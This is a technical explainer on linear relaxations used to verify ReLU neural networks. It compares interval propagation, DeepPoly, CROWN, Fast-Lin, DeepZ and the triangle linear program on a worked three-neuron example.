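# Linear relaxations of ReLU networks for verification: approximations computed during verification and ahead of time

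## What a linear relaxation is and when it is computed

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a required property for every input in some set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one may find a failure but can't prove that there are none. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, instead computes bounds on the output over the whole set at once. For large networks, it mostly does this by linear relaxation, which replaces each bent or curved function inside the network with straight lines that enclose it and are much easier to analyze.

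A researcher can work out a rule for drawing the lines before there is any network to verify, and the verifier then applies the rule with very little computation. Alternatively, the verifier can search for lines that suit the current proof, which takes longer but often gives tighter bounds.

### ReLU networks and verification queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum z, its pre-activation value, through an activation function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one in which every layer applies either ReLU or no activation function. If every neuron's on/off state is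 fixed, the network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Verification is difficult because some neurons switch between on and off as the input changes.

Bollig's first example is a network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). His second example keeps the structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, which he says makes it much less clear what the network computes. Trained networks are nearly always like the second example. Nobody can tell how they behave by reading the weights, so people ask whether they have particular properties instead.

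A verification query has three parts: a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property of the output that must hold for all of them. Researchers most often study robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses a picture of a handwritten 7 with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The allowed inputs are all pictures whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of the original, and the network must classify every one of them as a 7. The score for 7 must therefore exceed the score for each of the other nine digits, which gives nine linear conditions on the output. Other queries come from control systems. In another of the book's examples, a network scores the actions an aircraft can take to avoid an intruder, and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. If the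 intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

A query of this sort can be answered by finding a minimum. If the smallest value of "score for 7 minus score for 3" over the allowed inputs is above zero, that condition holds. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) formulates the same problem as finding the largest violation of the property.

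A three-neuron network is small enough to work every method through by hand. Call it the test network. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and its neurons are:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + 1)

In each query, we check whether an expression is positive for all allowed inputs. The expression is h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5 in Query 1, 2.5 − h1 − h2 in Query 2, and h1 + h2 + 0.5 in Query 3.

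The exact minimum output is 0.5 in all three queries, so all three properties are true. In Query 1, x1 + 1 is never negative, so h3 = x1 + 1. The sum h1 + h2 is at least 0 and at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, and it equals the larger of these when x2 = 0. The smallest output for a given x1 is therefore |x1| + 0.5, which is lowest at x1 = 0. In Query 2, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1 when both neurons are on and never exceeds 2 when only one is, so the output is at least 0.5. In Query 3, both neurons can be off, for instance at x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.

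### Why exact checking is hard

That algebra does not scale, because with n neurons that may each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to consider. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, so a method that is fast in general is unlikely to exist. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed justification for a "yes", and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

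The first half of their proof shows that the problem is in NP, using the on/off pattern as the justification. Given the pattern, each ReLU reduces to the linear conditions h = z and z ≥ 0 if the neuron is on, or h = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it is off. The result is a linear program, which *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) defines as a set of linear inequalities over real variables together with a linear quantity to minimise. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

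The proof that the problem is as hard as anything in NP translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into networks. In 3-SAT, one must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause, an "or" of three variables or their negations, is true. Let inputs 1 and 0 stand for true and false. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0, so a single neuron computes the "or". Inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.3, are harder to rule out. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The construction Katz and colleagues used when they announced NP-completeness in 2017 let some in-between values through, but both teams have since closed this gap.

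*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. These results concern the search for a violating input. Proving robustness means showing that no such input exists, which is a problem in coNP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a coNP-complete problem has no polynomial-time solution either unless P = NP.

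Worst-case theory does not determine how long a typical query takes, but early exact verifiers were slow in practice too. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. The paper's own method, which computes only a proven lower bound on the size of that change, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Exact methods then improved, and by 2021 Albarghouthi wrote that they could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which was still small compared with the networks in use.

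### Intervals: the cheapest sound bound

The verifier can prove a property without computing the exact minimum. In Query 1, any proven lower bound above zero is enough, and the true minimum of 0.5 leaves some room for error. The verifier can therefore compute a lower bound that takes less computation than the exact minimum and check whether it is positive. If it is not, the result is inconclusive because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose.

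The one thing the bound must never be is too optimistic. A method is sound if it never excludes a value that the network can really take. Loose but sound bounds cost proofs, whereas an unsound bound can "prove" a false property. (Most of this work treats the network as a function on real numbers. Albarghouthi points out that a network verified in that sense may still fail to be robust once the rounding in computer arithmetic comes in.)

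Interval propagation is the simplest sound method. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron forward through the network, using two rules. For a weighted sum, take the smallest and largest value of each term separately and add them up. For ReLU, apply ReLU to both limits, which works because the function never decreases. On the test network it goes like this:

1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−2, 2], and x1 + 1 lies in [0, 2].
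2. Applying ReLU to the limits puts h1, h2 and h3 each in [0, 2].
3. For each query, take the worst limit of every term. Query 1 gives 0 + 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5.

| Query | Output that must be positive | Exact minimum | Interval bound | Proof by intervals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| 2 | 2.5 − h1 − h2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | no |
| 3 | h1 + h2 + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

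Interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, so it loses the dependencies between neurons. The bound for Query 1 combines h3 = 2 with h1 = h2 = 0, but h3 = 2 requires x1 = 1, which makes h1 + h2 = 2. The bound for Query 2 combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 2, which would require x2 to be both 1 and −1. The bound for Query 3 is exact because its two terms can reach their lower limits at the same input. Albarghouthi gives an even clearer example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval propagation returns [−1, 1].

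The errors tend to accumulate as the network grows. In a small example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), intervals give an output range of [−56, 32], while an exact solver finds [−33, 18.89].

Intervals are still useful because every tighter method needs initial bounds. A neuron's pre-activation bounds, l and u, are the limits on the value z entering its activation function. Ehlers gets his first l and u from interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs to tighten them. The bounds also show which neurons need approximating. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every allowed input and ReLU(z) is z; if u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that stable neurons need no relaxation.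 In the test network, h3 is stable because its l is 0. The neurons h1 and h2 are unstable because l < 0 < u, so each may be on or off.

### From intervals to lines

An interval bounds h1 only by the constants 0 and 2, whereas a linear bound can vary with the input z and so preserve some of the dependencies that intervals lose.

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation value lies in [l, u]. A generator function takes l and u and returns four numbers,

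(l, u) → (a_l, b_l, a_u, b_u),

which are the slope and offset of a lower line and of an upper line. The subscripts stand for "lower" and "upper". For an activation function σ the soundness condition is

a_l·z + b_l ≤ σ(z) ≤ a_u·z + b_u for every z in [l, u].

Interval propagation fits the definition, with both slopes equal to zero. For ReLU on [−2, 2], it returns (0, 0, 0, 2), which represents the constant lines 0 and 2. A better upper line on the same interval is 0.5·z + 1, which equals ReLU at both ends (0 at z = −2 and 2 at z = 2) and lies above it in between. The general formulas for such lines were first derived by hand.

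The lines need not bound ReLU outside [l, u], so soundness is guaranteed only if l and u are themselves proven limits on z. It is also easy to swap the upper and lower bounds by mistake. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) prints the ReLU bounds this way. On [−2, 2], the printed version would make 0.5·z + 1 a lower bound on ReLU, which at z = 0 means 1 ≤ 0. The misprint is harmless in the paper, but the same mistake in a verifier's code would produce false proofs.

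### Back-substitution

Once every unstable neuron has linear bounds, the verifier can use back-substitution to bound the output. It starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its linear bounds, layer by layer, until only input variables remain.

The true minimum of h3 − h1 on the test network is 0, while intervals give a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2.

1. Check the sign in front of each neuron. h1 enters with a minus sign, so a lower bound on the whole expression needs an upper bound on h1, here 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1. Had the sign been plus, the lower line would have been the right one. h3 is stable, so x1 + 1 replaces it exactly.
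2. Substitute and collect terms: (x1 + 1) − 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 1 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2.
3. Minimise over the allowed inputs. Each variable goes to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest, so x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, and the bound is −1.

The resulting bound is halfway between the interval bound and the true value. The improvement comes entirely from collecting terms, because x1 occurs in both neurons and half of it cancels. Interval propagation replaces both neurons with numeric bounds before anything can cancel. For x + (−x), back-substitution gives exactly 0.

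In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the sign check and the substitution for each layer. Zhang and colleagues write out the general recursion and show that the last step has a closed formula for the usual input sets, so it needs no solver. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls that last step concretisation. The lines for a neuron in layer five, for example, depend on its l and u, and good values for these require back-substitution from layer five to the input, once for each limit. Kern and colleagues estimate that the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

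A linear programming solver can also compute the bound from all the lines. According to Kern and colleagues, when each neuron has exactly one lower and one upper line, back-substitution gives the same bound as the solver under mild conditions and is much faster. This equivalence no longer holds with more inequalities per neuron.

### Offline and online

Back-substitution gives a valid bound with any sound lines. The tightness of the bound depends on which lines are used, and therefore on how and when they were chosen.

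Offline synthesis means producing the generator function, or the data it uses, before any query is known. Online synthesis means searching for the coefficients or inequalities while the verifier works on a given query. Papers also describe work done in advance as "design time" or "static", and work done during verification as "runtime" or "application time". Kern and colleagues, however, apply "static" to any relaxation whose slope the verifier does not tune, even one that a solver constructs during the run.

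Even an offline method requires some computation at runtime. The bounds l and u depend on the network and the input set, so the verifier can compute the four coefficients for a neuron only when it reaches that neuron. The form of the rule and its parameters, however, can be fixed in advance. The constant lines of interval propagation have both fixed, and the verifier only plugs in values for l and u, such as −2 and 2. Because this step involves no search, the rule counts as offline. A rule may also fix its form in advance and leave a parameter open. For an unstable ReLU, α·z is a sound lower line for every slope α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can choose α while it works on the query. Paulsen and Wang's LinSyn fixes little in advance beyond the decision to use a linear bound, and the verifier calls it at runtime whenever it needs one.

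What must be proved depends on when the relaxation is computed. An online method needs lines that are sound only on the current interval, but it must find them again for each neuron and query. An offline rule must be sound on every interval [l, u] it might be applied to, which is much harder to prove, but one proof covers all later uses.

Computing a relaxation ahead of time also limits how its tightness can be measured. Paulsen and Wang say that the ideal lines make the final output range as narrow as possible, but that this measure involves every neuron in the network and is impractical to compute. The common practice is to use a local measure instead, such as the area between the lines and the activation function. Kern and colleagues object that the best lines by the local measure may not give the best bound on the output. An offline rule has little alternative, because the output in question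 is not known when the rule is made. In the test network, h1 and h2 have the same l and u in Query 1 as in Query 3, so a generator function that sees only l and u must return the same lines for both queries, even if the best lower line differs between them.

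## DeepPoly and CROWN: formulas derived by hand ahead of time

In 2018 and 2019, several research groups derived generator functions for ReLU by hand. These functions all use the same upper line for an unstable neuron but differ in the lower one. DeepPoly and CROWN use the lower line that minimizes the area between the two lines, while Fast-Lin, Neurify and DeepZ use one parallel to the upper line. Each rule is a short formula in l and u, so applying it takes only a few arithmetic operations per neuron.

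### The chord and the lower slopes

For an unstable neuron, l < 0 < u, so ReLU equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The chord is the line through these two end points:

u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On [−2, 2] this is the line 0.5·z + 1 used earlier. It is sound because it never falls below ReLU. For negative z, ReLU is 0, and the chord is at least 0 because z ≥ l. For positive z, ReLU is z, and the chord exceeds it by −l·(u − z)/(u − l), which is never negative because z ≤ u. No sound upper line is tighter, because any such line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, and therefore cannot pass below the chord in between.

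The lower line can be α·z for any α between 0 and 1, since α·z ≤ 0 when z is negative and α·z ≤ z when z is positive. A slope above 1 would fail at z = u, and a negative slope would fail at z = l. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, proves the upper and lower bounds together in a lemma of a few lines. The proof assumes only that l < 0 < u, so it covers every such interval that can arise during verification.

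The extreme slopes 0 and 1 give the lines 0 and z. Keeping both lines gives the triangle relaxation, which is tighter than keeping either one and is covered in the next section. But back-substitution would then have to try two lines for every unstable neuron with a positive coefficient, or up to 2ᵖ combinations for p such neurons. Singh and colleagues therefore allow only one lower line per neuron, which requires choosing α.

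### The minimum-area rule

DeepPoly chooses the slope that makes the region between the two lines as small as possible. The chord and the horizontal axis form a triangle with base u − l and height u, so the area under the chord is u(u − l)/2. The integral of α·z from l to u is α(u² − l²)/2. The enclosed area is the difference:

area = u(u − l)/2 − α(u² − l²)/2.

Because α appears only as a factor in the second term, the area is linear in α, so over the range from 0 to 1 it is smallest at one of the ends. The best slope is 1 if u > −l, which makes u² − l² positive, and 0 if u < −l. Roughly, the rule treats a neuron as on if most of its interval is positive and as off if most of it is negative.

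For l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1, so the rule gives slope 1. A lower line parallel to the chord has slope 3/4 and encloses an area of 3.

Zhang and colleagues had published the same rule in 2018 as part of CROWN. They minimise the area between the lower line and ReLU, which is equivalent to minimising the area between the two lines because the upper line, the chord, is fixed. The two papers differ only when u = −l, where every α gives the same area. DeepPoly then uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. Paulsen and Wang print DeepPoly's version of the rule with the upper and lower sides swapped.

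With slope 1, the lower line z is negative for negative z, so the relaxation allows outputs as low as l, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. DeepPoly also stores a numeric range for each neuron's output, and Singh and colleagues set the lower end of that range to l in this case. Setting it to 0 would break the rule that the stored range must contain every output the two lines allow. Their proofs and their fast computation both depend on this rule.

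### The parallel rule

The other common choice gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, u/(u − l). Three groups arrived at this choice in 2018, each for a different reason.

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) present Fast-Lin, a method designed for speed. It computes an upper and a lower bound on each output by back-substitution. These bounds normally need separate coefficients, because a neuron's upper line goes into one bound and its lower line into the other. Fast-Lin makes the two lines parallel, so one matrix of coefficients serves both bounds and only the constant terms differ. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter had reached the same layer-by-layer procedure by a different route, through the dual of a linear program.

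Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, chose α to minimize the largest gap between ReLU and the line α·z. The gap is (1 − α)·u at the right end of the interval and −α·l at the left end. Raising α shrinks the first and widens the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at α = u/(u − l). Both gaps are then −l·u/(u − l), which is also the largest gap between ReLU and the chord. Their verifier, Neurify, carries a lower and an upper expression in the input variables forward through the network. Each expression has its own numeric limits, so the two slopes may differ in deeper layers. An earlier system, ReluVal, replaced the expressions with a plain interval at every unstable neuron, which allowed an error of up to u.

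For DeepZ, parallel lines are a requirement of the method. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, represent the possible values of a layer as a zonotope. Each neuron has a single expression, made up of a constant plus multiples of "noise symbols" that can each take any value from −1 to 1. Neurons share these symbols, and that is how the method remembers dependencies between them. An unstable ReLU becomes

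λ·z + μ + μ·ε, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −l·u/(2(u − l)),

where ε is a new noise symbol. As ε runs from −1 to 1, the expression sweeps out a parallelogram whose lower edge is λ·z and whose upper edge is the chord. Only one slope λ is available, so choosing λ = 0 would make the upper line horizontal as well. DeepZ's authors prove that u/(u − l) gives the parallelogram of least area. DeepZ and DeepPoly therefore both minimise area and still disagree, because DeepPoly may tilt its lower line without moving the upper one.

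The interval [−1, 3] shows how the criteria diverge:

| Lower slope | Area below the chord | Largest gap between ReLU and the lower line | Area if the upper line must be parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 3/4 (parallel to the chord) | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The restriction lets DeepZ avoid back-substitution. Its expressions are already written in terms of the inputs and the noise symbols, so the verifier needs only one forward pass through the network. The ReLU step takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols, which grows by one with every unstable neuron.

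### What the formulas cost

Applying any of these rules to a neuron takes constant time once l and u are known. For DeepPoly and CROWN, nearly all of the computation goes into finding l and u by back-substitution. Singh and colleagues estimate that bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²·L operations, where L is the number of layers and n is the size of the widest one. There are up to n·L neurons to bound, so a full pass takes on the order of n³·L² operations, which is also the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. The work therefore grows quadratically with depth, as noted earlier, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

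The verifier can reduce this computation by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and using the numeric bounds there, but the resulting bounds are looser. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that is equally precise and significantly faster on most networks.

DeepPoly and DeepZ also account for rounding errors, which adds overhead. They replace each coefficient with a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so that their proofs also hold in floating-point arithmetic. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin does not do this and may miss real violations.

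Someone also has to derive new formulas by hand for each new activation function. Zhang and colleagues worked out separate lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan. In 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* extended the ReLU relaxation to PReLU, a variant with a small learned slope for negative inputs, because existing verifiers did not support it. Replacing PReLU with ReLU would have avoided this work but lowered the quality of the network's reconstructed images by about 2 decibels.

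### The original comparisons

The papers on Fast-Lin and CROWN measure a certified radius, the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that no change of size ε alters the network's decision. Because l and u depend on ε, the verifier finds the radius by binary search and repeats the full pass for every ε it tries.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with the exact solver Reluplex on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the smallest pixel change that altered the classification averaged 0.078. Fast-Lin certified that changes up to an average of 0.031 were safe, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Linear programming certified only slightly larger changes, up to 0.032, so most of the gap between Fast-Lin's result and the exact value did not come from the choice of lower slope.

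In the worst case, no fast method can avoid a large gap. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. (Their theorem measures a change by adding up the absolute changes to all inputs.)

CROWN then improved on Fast-Lin by changing the lower slope. Its certified radii were 19–21% larger than Fast-Lin's on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The extra coefficients made CROWN 1.7 to 2.3 times slower on these networks. Wang and colleagues found that Neurify's relaxation gave output ranges about half as wide as interval arithmetic did, for example 102 instead of 230 on a network with 100 ReLUs.

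For DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues counted how many images each verifier could prove robust, using those of the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly. They let every pixel change by up to 0.01:

| MNIST network | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hidden layers, 1,810 neurons | 46% | 69% |
| 4 hidden layers, 4,106 neurons | 58% | 79% |

DeepPoly was also up to four times faster on the first network and up to 2.5 times faster on the second. The authors ran both Fast-Lin and DeepZ on a smaller network, where they proved the same share of properties, and they state that the two are equally precise on feed-forward ReLU networks in general. DeepPoly also left fewer neurons unstable than DeepZ. Tighter bounds in early layers show that some later neurons are always on or always off, and those neurons add no error of their own.

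The results were less one-sided on convolutional networks, in which each neuron sees only a small patch of the previous layer. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, trained so as to be easier to verify, the figures were:

| Allowed change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |

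DeepZ was faster here because most coefficients in a convolutional layer are zero, and zonotopes exploit this better. DeepPoly's minimum-area rule usually proved more, but not on every network. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks, but the row for 0.2 is an exception, and they report others on smaller convolutional networks.

### The rules on the test network

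The test network shows how a rule can outperform another whose relaxation has a smaller or equal area. Its neurons h1 and h2 have the same inputs as the first hidden layer in DeepPoly's running example, and both have l = −2 and u = 2. This is the tied case, in which every lower slope gives a relaxation with an area of 4. DeepPoly uses slope 0, CROWN uses slope 1, and the parallel rule uses slope 1/2.

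In Query 1, h1 and h2 enter with a plus sign, so the verifier replaces them with their lower lines. Write α1 and α2 for the two slopes. Then h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5 is at least

α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 − x2) − (x1 + 1) + 1.5 = (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5.

Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so the minimum is 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. If both slopes are 0 or both are 1, the coefficient of x1 is −1 or 1 and the bound is −0.5. If one slope is 0 and the other is 1, the x1 terms cancel, but the coefficient of x2 is −1 or 1 and the bound is again −0.5. If both slopes are 1/2, the x1 and x2 terms both cancel and the bound is 0.5, the exact minimum.

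Query 3 lacks the term −h3, which reverses the outcome. The lower bound is now (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5, and its minimum is 0.5 minus twice the larger slope. Slope 0 gives the exact answer, 0.5, and slope 1/2 gives −0.5. Slope 1 gives −1.5, which is worse than plain intervals, because the line z allows negative values of h1 and h2. DeepPoly proves Query 3 and CROWN does not, solely because they break ties differently.

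In Query 2, h1 and h2 enter with a minus sign, so the bound uses only the chord, and the choice of lower slope doesn't affect it. The bound is 2.5 − (0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1) − (0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1) = 0.5 − x1, which is −0.5 at x1 = 1.

| Query | Exact minimum | Intervals | Slope 0 (DeepPoly) | Slope 1 (CROWN) | Slope 1/2 (Fast-Lin, Neurify, DeepZ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
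| 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

No single rule that depends only on l and u can prove the properties in both Query 1 and Query 3, because it must use the same slope α throughout. The bound for Query 1 is positive only if α lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, whereas Query 3 needs α below 1/4. A verifier could run two rules and keep the better bound for each query, but in a large network the best slopes may differ from neuron to neuron, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to try them all.

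In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) also conclude from earlier work on ReLU networks that always choosing the bounds with the smallest gap can be less precise than choosing bounds to suit the property being verified. A later method, α-CROWN, does the latter by adjusting the slopes separately for each query.

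## The triangle linear program and the limit of one-neuron relaxations

DeepPoly and similar methods keep only one lower line per unstable neuron. A linear program can include both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, and the solver finds the best combination for each query. Ehlers proposed this triangle relaxation in 2017. No convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, as a function of z alone, can be tighter, which limits the precision of all verifiers that use such relaxations.

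### Three inequalities per unstable neuron

For an unstable neuron with input z and output h, the relaxation consists of three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two together mean h ≥ ReLU(z), and the third is the chord. They enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of ReLU, so any convex region that contains the graph must contain the triangle.

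The triangle's area is −l·u/2. On [−1, 3] this is 1.5, compared with 2 for a relaxation that uses the best single lower line. On [−2, 2] it is 2, half the area of a relaxation that uses any single lower line.

### One program for the whole network

The verifier then combines the constraints for all neurons into one linear program. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write it out with one variable for each input and two for each neuron, z and h. For Query 1 on the test network, the program minimises h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5 subject to:

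- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and z3 = x1 + 1
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1 and h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1
- h3 = z3, because this neuron is stable

That makes 8 variables, 4 equations and 10 inequalities. In general, a network with m inputs and n neurons, k of them unstable, needs m + 2n variables, 2n − k equations and 2m + 3k inequalities. For a network with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this gives 1,184 variables and at most 2,168 inequalities. The program's size grows linearly with the number of inputs and neurons, whereas the number of on/off patterns doubles with every unstable neuron.

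Every real run of the network satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is a sound lower bound on the true minimum. It may be strictly lower, because the constraints also allow combinations of values that the network never produces.

| Query | Exact minimum | Best bound from the hand-derived rules | Triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 (slope 1/2) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 (any slope) | −0.5 |
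| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 (slope 0) | 0.5 |

In Queries 1 and 3, minimising the output pushes h1 and h2 down to the two lower lines, which together are exactly ReLU. The program therefore minimises the true function and proves both properties, whereas no single rule based on l and u could prove both.

In Query 2, h1 and h2 have negative coefficients, so the program sets them to their upper bounds, the chords. Its output reaches −0.5 at x = (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1 and both chords allow h = 1.5. The real network has h1 = h2 = 1 at that input and outputs 0.5, so the solver's point is not a real violation.

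No other choice of lines can fix this. Any sound lines for h1 must allow the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which lie on the graph of ReLU, and so must allow every point on the segment between them, including (1, 1.5). The same holds for h2, so every pair of one-neuron relaxations allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 at x = (1, 0). An inequality that links the two neurons, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2, would exclude this combination, and later methods add such inequalities.

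### Two more programs for every neuron

The chord depends on l and u, so loose pre-activation bounds make the program loose. If l and u both double, the area of the triangle quadruples. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a box of inputs, because each z is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently. Interval bounds are therefore enough for the test network. In deeper layers, the inputs to a neuron depend on one another, and interval arithmetic does not account for this.

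The verifier finds the best l that the relaxation can prove for a deeper neuron by minimising the neuron's z subject to the constraints of all earlier layers. Maximising z gives u. Each neuron therefore needs two more linear programs, and the verifier must work through the layers in order because each layer's triangles depend on these bounds. Programs within the same layer are independent and can run in parallel.

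Ehlers also adds constraints that describe a violation of the property. The resulting bounds l and u can be tighter than bounds for all inputs. They hold only for inputs that might violate the property, which is enough when searching for a violation. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which may tighten the bounds further, so his verifier Planet repeats the process. It stops when the total change falls below 1.0, or after 5,000 updates if every neuron has had at least three.

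Planet is an exact verifier that uses the relaxation to discard large groups of on/off patterns. Ehlers tested it on 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between vehicles. The general-purpose solvers Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on these queries until he added the relaxation's inequalities to their input. Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

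Solving these programs soon becomes impractically slow. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving roughly 10,000 programs per image. At about 10 seconds each, that takes more than a day.

### The dual: a bound without a solver

Wong and Kolter wanted to train networks to be provably robust, which requires a new bound for every training image each time the weights change. Solving even one linear program per image would have taken too long, so they worked with the dual program instead.

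The dual of a minimisation program searches for the best proof of a lower bound. Such a proof assigns weights to the constraints, with non-negative weights for the inequalities, and adds them up so that only the objective and a constant remain. Query 1 has a short one:

1. Add half of h1 ≥ 0 to half of h1 ≥ z1. The result is h1 ≥ 0.5·z1.
2. Do the same for h2 and add the two results: h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5·(z1 + z2) = x1.
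3. Substitute h3 = x1 + 1. The objective is at least x1 − (x1 + 1) + 1.5 = 0.5.

Different weights might have given a worse constant, but the inequality would still hold. Any feasible point of the dual therefore gives a sound bound, so a dual search can stop at any time and return the bound it has found. If a solver for the original program stops early, it may have only a value above the minimum, which is not a sound lower bound.

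The lower slope α also comes from the weights, since putting weight α on h ≥ z and weight 1 − α on h ≥ 0 gives h ≥ α·z, the single lower line that DeepPoly and CROWN use. Wong and Kolter proved that, once l and u are fixed, the whole dual reduces to choosing one α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. They compute the bound for a given choice in one backward pass, the same computation as back-substitution. At an unstable neuron, the pass multiplies a positive coefficient by α and a negative one by the chord's slope, u/(u − l).

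With the best α for every neuron, the result equals the minimum of the triangle program. The three inequalities are therefore a formula fixed ahead of time, and the solver in effect searches for the slopes during verification.

Wong and Kolter skipped that search and set every α to u/(u − l), the parallel rule. With this choice, the multiplier doesn't depend on the sign of the coefficient, so the backward pass is linear.

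The same procedure computes l and u if the verifier treats each neuron's z as the output. Wong and Kolter call this the part of their method that scales worst, because it takes a pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron.

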